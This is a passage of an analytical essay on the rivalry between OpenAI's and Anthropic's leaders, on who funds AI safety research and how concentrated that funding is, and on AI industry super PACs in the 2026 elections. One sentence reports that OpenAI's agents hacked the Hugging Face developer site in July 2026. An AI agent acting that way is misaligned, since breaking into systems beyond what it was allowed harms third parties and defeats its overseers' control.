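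The accounts disagree about how close they came to trying it and how the plan ended. Hagey and Jin write that the idea circulated briefly, while Farrow and Marantz write that executives grew increasingly excited and raised it with at least one potential donor. Farrow and Marantz say OpenAI dropped the plan within weeks because several employees were talking about quitting, but in Roose's version it lapsed once Microsoft became involved. The emails from Musk's lawsuit fit the earlier ending better. By the beginning of 2018 the founders were discussing a digital currency, large donors and Tesla, and Microsoft does not appear as a serious partner until much later that year.

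Brockman's motives may have been better than his critics suggest. In September 2017 he and Sutskever had risked losing Musk's money because they did not want one man to control AGI. Selling it to every major power at once would also have kept any one party from controlling it. Amodei feared that the bidding itself would be dangerous, so he and Brockman disagreed about safety at least as much as about money. But the question of selling AGI came up only because of money, since Musk had stopped his quarterly payments that summer.

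### Promises, language models and peer reviews

When Musk left the board in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither man would be in charge, and Altman did. Then Brockman mentioned in a meeting that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei felt this conflicted with Altman's promise to him. Altman could have kept both promises, because Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to fire him without running the company. But each side had reason to think it had the upper hand, and Altman does not seem to have corrected either of them.

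The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Daniela Amodei led the project with him. Brockman wanted to join. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused, and Brockman appealed to Altman. Daniela offered to give up her position rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, one of which was that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that executives were using him in their dispute. Altman and Brockman gave way, and Brockman stayed off the project.

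In November 2019 Altman emailed the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research, saying that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Hagey and Jin report, Amodei had promised to stop disparaging projects that he doubted but his colleagues wanted to pursue. The email is some of the best evidence that credit mattered to Amodei, because Altman wrote it at the time as part of a settlement. The terms included equal publicity, which suggests that someone had complained about unequal publicity.

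The truce lasted a few months. Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The Amodeis began to shout at him. This is the most damaging anecdote about Altman's honesty in Hagey and Jin's article, but only four people were in the room, and at least three of them have a stake in how it is told. Altman also had some reason to worry about what reached the board, since Daniela's husband was a member.

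In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. He had shown Altman the text beforehand, and Altman called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

### Safety, power and credit

Roose's extract contains the strongest case that Amodei left over safety. Amodei was worried about misuse of GPT-3, so before OpenAI opened it to outside customers, he asked Altman which companies had approval. Altman sent a list, and Amodei says he later found a longer one. Amodei also wanted the 2019 contract with Microsoft to protect OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival project rather than race it. He believes Altman gave up this protection and misled him about it, and Altman says he does not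 remember the dispute, according to 量子位. In 2020 Altman proposed giving the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically in public, early access to GPT-3, and Clark stopped it. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, presents the split mainly as a clash over how seriously to take the danger of catastrophe. On her account, Amodei expected OpenAI to build something so powerful that he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a threat to humanity.

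Insiders also describe disputes over power and credit. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei thought Altman played down his contributions, and that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because Amodei had done more of the work on it. In 2018, Amodei became angry when he learned, while checking a fact on one of Brockman's slides, that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. According to 龙, a former colleague told Roose that Amodei would end arguments by declaring his own position the moral one. OpenAI's managers began to suspect that he was using safety to gain control over decisions.

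Some of these disputes can be classified as being about safety or about personal rivalry. Amodei could not have expected any credit for opposing the countries plan, while none of the reporters gives a safety reason for keeping Brockman away from the language models. Amodei's last demands are the hardest to classify. Roose reports that he wanted the safety team, under his leadership, to be able to stop product launches. Hagey and Jin report that, when Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, he insisted on reporting directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. A veto over launches was a reasonable safeguard, and Altman had proposed in 2015 that OpenAI's board hold one, but Amodei's proposal would have put it under his own control.

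Sutskever is the most useful witness on Altman's honesty because Amodei wanted him and others out of charge in 2018, and he stayed at OpenAI after Amodei left. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an adaptation of Hao's book, reports that in 2023 Sutskever told three board members he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". He had his own quarrels with Altman by then, but he had no reason to make Anthropic look good. His view makes it more likely that Amodei's distrust was justified, though it does not show that distrust was the main reason Amodei left.

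### Leaving

In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked with him on how models improve as they grow, suggested that they start their own company instead. The seven future founders later set up a secret Slack channel called BATNA, business-school shorthand for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. They called the negotiations "The Divorce". Under the final terms, they had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff and then could not poach anyone for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

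Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Clark typed "I love you all" in the chat, and then OpenAI cut off Anthropic's seven founders and locked their laptops. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen employees who left with the Amodeis, including the other five founders. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei had divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which research the dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The founders planned a lab of about 50 people and guessed that AGI would cost around $10 billion.

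Without the quarrels, a few safety researchers would probably still have left OpenAI, because its need for Microsoft's money would have set some of them against its managers under almost any chief executive. But they might have gone to DeepMind or to universities. Starting a rival took people who knew how to train the largest models, trusted each other, and left together. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, the nearest later equivalent, did not appear until 2024. A reasonable guess is that the quarrels led to a safety-minded rival about three years early. They probably also made it much stronger, because it began with people who had built GPT-3. If Altman had agreed to Amodei's terms, most of those people would probably have stayed, at least for a while.

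### ChatGPT's two weeks

The best-known claim about how the rivalry affected the technology comes from Reuters, which reported in June 2026 that Altman had ordered staff to hurry the release of ChatGPT after hearing of Anthropic's chatbot. The report came three and a half years after the event and cites four sources "familiar with the matter". Readers cannot tell whether these sources heard Altman give the order or learned of it later, or which company they worked for. Four sources are much better than one only if they learned of it separately. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, according to the version of the story in Daily Sabah.

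If the claim is true, the order could only have changed the release date. Two weeks is far too short to train a large language model, so OpenAI must already have had the model and most of the product. We can't judge the order's effect without knowing how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited, which the claim doesn't include. If OpenAI had planned to launch in January, the rumour brought the launch forward by about six weeks. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, but that date is an imperfect guide to when it would otherwise have launched, because ChatGPT's success may have hurried Anthropic too.

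The two companies still time releases against each other. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI obviously had its model ready. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that people now bet on each lab following the other's releases. This rivalry can shorten the last stage of testing, which matters for safety, but it has much less effect on when a capability is first developed. Two companies with the same customers would behave this way even if their leaders were friends.

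### The rivalry in 2026

Anthropic bought its first Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 for millions of dollars. They had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The ads did not name OpenAI, but Fortune (2026) called them a jab at the company, which planned to sell advertising inside ChatGPT. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Later that month, he and Amodei declined to join hands at the New Delhi summit.

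In private, Amodei used stronger language. He compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, according to Hagey and Jin. The tobacco comparison was also part of a marketing strategy, which people inside Anthropic described as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". Amodei surely dislikes Altman, but Anthropic also earns money from the contrast between them. The advertisements are therefore poor evidence that hostility changed a decision, because any smaller rival with an ad-free product would have been tempted to make them.

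In May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to file to go public before Anthropic, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks put barriers between their own teams to prevent leaks. Reuters reported that both companies wanted to list first, partly to influence how investors would value them and partly for the more personal reason of establishing their own chief executive as the leading voice of AI.

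Anthropic went public first. By late November it was worth about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI, still private, was worth about $1.25 trillion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Going first seems to have brought Anthropic no obvious advantage in value so far, and it also brought some of the trouble its founders had left behind at OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Amodei left OpenAI believing that commercial pressure would weaken its safety work, and his old allies now worry about the same thing at Anthropic.

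Altman and Amodei have taken similar positions on the speed of AI despite their feud. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Such statements are weak evidence of a secret pact, but they suggest that competition law may be a bigger obstacle to coordination than personal dislike.

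### How far to trust the insiders

Almost everyone who spoke to these reporters had something to gain. Customers and recruits are more likely to choose Anthropic if they believe its founders left over safety. OpenAI benefits if people believe they left to gain power, and some of its staff describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and say they disguise ambition as virtue. Several of the accounts appeared in 2026, while both companies were preparing to sell shares. The promise not to disparage each other may also have encouraged people to speak anonymously, which makes their claims harder to check.

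Hindsight is another problem. By 2026 the two companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars, which gave people reason to search their memories for the origins of the quarrel. A similar search would turn up slights and broken promises at most start-ups, including those that never split. Hagey and Jin's article would explain the split more convincingly if it compared OpenAI with a company whose founders fought just as much but stayed together.

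The method also favours explanations based on personality, because a reporter who asks a hundred people about Altman will hear mostly about Altman and little about factors such as the price of processors. Plenty of researchers share Amodei's worries about catastrophe without having read his favourite book, which is about the atomic bomb, so VandeHei overstates the case when he writes, summarising Roose, that Amodei's warnings can be traced entirely to the bomb. Farrow has suggested that the real story is not just about one executive, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI's Future*.

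Insiders' accounts are most reliable where people with opposing interests agree, or where a document from the time supports them. The accounts of the countries plan and of Amodei's desire for recognition meet that standard. The accounts of the private conversations about Microsoft's contract do not, because they come only from Amodei and Altman, who contradict each other. The peer reviews from March 2020 would probably be better evidence about the split than many more interviews, because the executives wrote them before anyone had a rival company to defend.

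## Who has paid for AI safety research

Many foundations publish their grants, which makes grants easier to study than feuds. Most of the money for AI safety research outside the labs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first round, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They supply most of the funds of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker Karnofsky led when it was called Open Philanthropy.

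Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training researchers) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### Totals and shares

The best overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by the small grant platform Manifund. The table uses the bulletin's figures, many of which are estimates from public statements, and adds the 2025 grants of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded and that campaigns on AI risk. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

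| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 71% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors it advises | 60 | 10% | 200 | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Tallinn; also Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
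| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| FLI | Past gifts | 7 | 1% | no figure | – |
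| Four smaller funders | Various | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | | 573 | | 1,852 | |

The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of each funder's squared share. In 2025, Coefficient's share was 0.713, Longview's 0.105, SFF's 0.061 and Macroscopic's 0.052. The squares of the other shares add up to about 0.001.

1 ÷ (0.713² + 0.105² + 0.061² + 0.052² + 0.001) = 1 ÷ 0.527 ≈ 1.9

Nine funders gave money, but the funding was about as concentrated as if it had come from two equal donors. Without Coefficient, the total falls to $164 million and the sum of the squared shares to 0.227, so the effective number of funders rises to 4.4. The other eight gave more similar amounts, but together they provided only 29% of the money.

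The same calculation for 2026 gives an effective number of 1 ÷ 0.330, or 3.0, and 5.5 without Coefficient. Safety funding will therefore be less concentrated than in 2025 if funders follow their plans, which is very uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grantees by November, and Longview's target of $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview only repeated its 2025 giving, the effective number would be 2.1. Funders also share donors. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Tallinn. Counting that money as his own lowers the 2026 figure from 3.0 to 2.9.

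Governments contribute less than we might expect. The main US body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, while NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists its budget as $11 million, with a request for $28 million for 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do what the government has already asked of it.

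Britain spends more through its AI Security Institute, which has advertised funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), mostly for its own staff and tests. Adding both governments to the 2025 table gives them about 15% of the total and raises the effective number from 1.9 to 2.5.

Some public funding includes private money. UK AISI's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for outside researchers, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The institute tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

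### What the totals leave out

The biggest omission is the labs' own spending on safety. No lab publishes a figure that outsiders could compare with these grants, and the line between safety work and ordinary product work is blurry. A lab with 300 safety staff, each costing $1 million in pay and computing, would spend $300 million a year. Among outside funders, only Coefficient plans to give that much in 2026. Labs' promises are not a reliable guide to what they spend. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but former staff later told Fortune that the team never got close to that much.

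The totals also mix money promised with money already paid. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, and its recent grants are large and last for years, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants, among them $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend).

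Funding totals also depend on what people count as safety research. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, but a LessWrong analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki (2026) found $28 million of technical safety grants in Coefficient's public records for that year. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the AI news outlet Transformer counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. Transformer also disclosed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) was its main funder, so some of the reporting on this donor depends on the donor's money.

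Announcements can also make a grantee's funding look more diverse than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) thanks five principal supporters of the research group, but a grant record reproduced by Longterm Wiki (2026) shows that $28.7 million of the total came from Coefficient. The other four therefore provided only a small part, perhaps as little as 5%.

Manifund's *Trace* (2026), a database of safety grants, goes further back than the bulletin. By November it covered $3.5 billion in grants and more than 800 funders. But it fills gaps with estimates, and AI does most of the sorting by topic, so it is better for finding individual grants than for measuring trends.

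### What the donors believed

Musk funded the first sizeable round of AI safety grants. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million, and that summer FLI divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. In between, Altman emailed him to propose a lab. Within a few months, the same fear of AI led Musk to fund both research on its dangers and a company to build it.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. At $10 million a year, this was about half of what Musk was then giving. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, so it was openly buying influence over how a leading lab handled safety. It also disclosed Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis.

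Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 gave it a voice on OpenAI's board for about six years, but not enough influence to win the one open fight with the company's chief executive. Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021, after his wife had co-founded Anthropic, where he went to work in 2025. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021 and would probably not have been there without the grant. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman. He was back within days, Toner lost her seat, and OpenAI's commercial side came out stronger.

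Tallinn and Bankman-Fried invested directly in a lab, Anthropic. When Tallinn led its $124 million round in 2021, venture capitalists were already interested in language models, and a team that had built GPT-3 could probably have raised a similar sum within a few months. The terms of Tallinn's money mattered more than the amount, since he cared about safety and was unlikely to press for quick products. He still had doubts, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a safety-focused lab but that this was also proliferation.

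Bankman-Fried's money would have been harder to replace. He and his companies put in about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. Anthropic had no product, and the most comparable start-up, Inflection, raised $225 million that spring. Without him, Anthropic would probably still have existed, but it would have had less computing power in the year it built Claude. That one investment probably influenced frontier AI more than all of his grants did.

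Donors also influence a field by choosing what not to fund. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, stopped funding some topics that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. One was the moral status of digital minds, or whether AI systems could have interests that matter. Longview and Macroscopic have since funded work on that question, though their budgets are much smaller. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, also lost Good Ventures' support, but two years later Moskovitz was among the first funders of its grant round, Lightcone Commons.

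Tallinn leaves more of the choosing to others. SFF asks a panel of part-time recommenders to rate applications, and its funders then decide. The organisers expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the 2026 round's "Freedom" track but gave $31 million. Tallinn's values still limit what SFF funds. His stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and in October SFF withdrew an announced grant because of the researcher's public statements.

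Small donors matter mostly at the beginning. According to *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution before Coefficient's $160 million grant. Nobody knows whether another funder would have started Timaeus, but at least several could have given that amount. Small donors can't fund a field this large on their own. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that one public fund for global catastrophic risks took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Coefficient gave roughly 270 times the fund's total.

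### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effects of losing a patron, because it was unrelated to the quality of AI safety research and almost nobody in the field expected it.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises were left without the money.

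Some grantees also risked losing money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate can recover certain payments a failing company made before it collapsed, and gifts are especially exposed because the company got nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.) The Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million grant without waiting for a lawsuit. FTX's estate investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety and sued Lightcone for about $5 million.

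Within days, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX's funding. McAleese, in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, lists grants from it to the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety dated that same month. Grants usually take longer than that to prepare, so these two may already have been in progress. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its other new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much more it now had to cover. Its resources had shrunk because Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Tallinn's response took longer and was larger. SFF gave about $7 million to AI safety in 2022, by McAleese's figures, and $33 million across all its causes in 2023.

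AI safety research as a whole recovered within about a year, though some people surely left the field in the meantime. I don't find the recovery very reassuring.

ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and brought AI risk far more attention, so part of the recovery may not have been due to resilient funding. FTX was also not the largest donor. If Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving in 2025, the other donors would have had to replace $409 million from budgets totaling $164 million.

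FTX's collapse hardly hurt Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had already paid for his shares, so the company kept the money, and Google was investing about $300 million in it by early 2023. The FTX estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers. The charities were in a weaker position because they depended on instalments that had not arrived.

### Did rich donors narrow the field?

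The harshest criticism of this funding comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their rich believers are paying both to build AGI and to make it safe. They also argue that nobody can test whether AGI is safe because nobody can say exactly what it is for, and that the effort to build it safely draws money and talent away from addressing the harm that existing AI does.

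The history of eugenics is weak evidence about the quality of safety research. The point about money is stronger, because Musk, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all funded both safety research and a frontier lab.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a more careful case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that these reinforce one another. A newcomer might read the forum, get career advice from a group that the same donors support, win a prize and then apply to those donors for a grant. Nobody has to suppress dissent, because people who disagree with the premises are less likely to take this path. The concentration of funding fits this account, as does the Longterm Wiki's record that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024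 went to evaluations and benchmarks. But governments and labs also wanted evaluations at the time, so the donor may have been following demand.

Donors reply that nobody else was paying. Asked whether organisations such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said, "That specific infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The record mostly supports him, though he has an interest in saying so. When the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe AI systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. OpenAI called in two outside groups to examine how its agents had hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, and Redwood was one of them.

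The reply is true of research on catastrophic risks, but not of research on AI's harms in general. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and some of them had also helped Gebru start her own institute. Other donors had money and chose different problems. That weakens the claim that safety donors deprived other work of money, but supports the claim that the beliefs of a few people decided what counted as AI safety.

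Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, argues in *Just Giving* that large foundations are in tension with democracy. He says their best defence is to try long-term experiments that governments and companies won't. By that standard the early safety grants did well, since Britain and the United States later set up institutes for some of the same work. Later grants look more doubtful. Berger complains that government institutes struggle to keep their staff, but Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been the UK institute's chief scientist before he got Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

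### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the cost of such giving to other shareholders already shows in the company's accounts. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $300 billion.

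Berger told Smith that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate assumes donors spend 10% of their assets each year, which is a fast pace. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Much of the money will also go to causes other than AI safety. Workers at AI companies have enthusiastically taken up farm animal welfare, and Fortune (2026) describes a $250,000 matching offer for it that donors used up in less than two days. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

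The value of the pledges depends on the shares of one company, Anthropic. The founders' pledge was worth about $20 billion in January, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026), and more than five times as much by November. Anthropic's value then fell from $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut to about $1.2 trillion by the end of the month. A fall of that size would take about $22 billion off a $112 billion pledge, more than twenty times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

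Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the valuations of frontier AI companies. The 2026 table supports this. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic (then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research) all invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI for its money. Funders with these connections account for 77% of the expected total. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it. Much of their fortune comes from Facebook, but Meta's shares would probably fall in an AI crash too.

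In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, recounts asking several people in the field how likely it was that the leading labs would lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One answered that the chance was "not that low". Another suggested that it might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That reasoning applies if AI stalls, but valuations can also collapse because of debt, regulation or competition while the technology keeps improving, as internet shares did in 2000. Safety researchers would then lose their funding before finishing their work.

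Earlier donors offer mixed evidence on whether Anthropic's founders would pay people to criticise Anthropic. Tallinn supports campaigns to restrict AI, which could hurt his own investments. Coefficient now gives the equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth. The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

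How much the new money would diversify funding depends on how independently the founders give. If they spend a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year, or $160 million from each of the seven. The effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 6.7 if each founder chose grants separately. It would be 3.7 if they acted as one funder, and 1.9, the same as in 2025, if they gave everything through Coefficient. In all three cases, a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce all seven founders' giving at once, unless they had already sold their shares.

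## Campaign money, lobbying and personal quarrels in AI policy

Several founders and funders of the labs now also fund American political campaigns. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a group that wants light regulation of AI, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to that group's main opponent. US law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, but a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so we know much more about who gave than about what the money achieved.

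### The super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, planning to spend $100 million on AI-friendly politicians in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It supports a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics. *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's Citation Needed tracker of FEC records, lists $80.8 million in receipts for the network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each.

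Three households supplied about 93% of the money. Andreessen and Horowitz are best counted as one donor, because their firm made the payments. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for the first quarter, lists a single $25 million gift from the firm's management company and attributes half to each man. Counted this way, the effective number of funders is 1 ÷ (0.62² + 0.31²), or about 2.1, close to the 1.9 for AI safety grants in 2025.

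The table gives the main AI groups in the 2026 elections.

| Group | What it wants | Largest known donors | Spending on 2026 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal rulebook | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50M; the Brockmans, $25M | $37.6M |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, at least $20M to the parent non-profit, not for elections; Anthropic staff, $3.2M | $23.3M by 22 October |
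| Meta's four committees | State politicians friendly to the industry | Meta, $65M in two of the four | $1.9M by June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Strong safety rules and workers' rights | Tech workers, part of $0.7M raised by June | no figure |

The figures for Public First come from Citation Needed's *Public First*, those for Meta from the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, and the Guardrails Alliance's receipts from Inc. (2026). These amounts are all far below the more than $250 million that Musk spent helping Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

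The groups claim to have raised more than their filings show. Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but that figure includes money raised by affiliated non-profits, which don't have to name their donors.

Public First's money is harder to trace than its opponent's. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit of this kind, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives only the group's own total. The one disclosed donor, Anthropic, barred the group from using its $20 million to influence federal elections. But the non-profit sent millions to its super PACs, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of this must have come from undisclosed donors. In the second quarter alone, the non-profit gave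 nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The many headlines that called the two networks Anthropic's and OpenAI's were therefore misleading. OpenAI gave nothing to Leading the Future, and Anthropic's money could not legally pay for the ads. Still, Anthropic's gift covered work that the non-profit would otherwise have funded with other donors' money, which left more of that money for elections.

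### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) had said that no outside political group represented the company and that the couple had given in a personal capacity.

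Employees seem to have caused the retreat. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. Staff had already pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May. Some OpenAI employees then gave money to the other side, pooling more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates who favoured regulation.

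Brockman's views were less separate from his company's than OpenAI made them sound. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC. The director of its affiliated non-profit told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company ever gave money. The director may have been speaking loosely and meant Brockman, though that would also suggest that people inside the network did not distinguish between Brockman and OpenAI.

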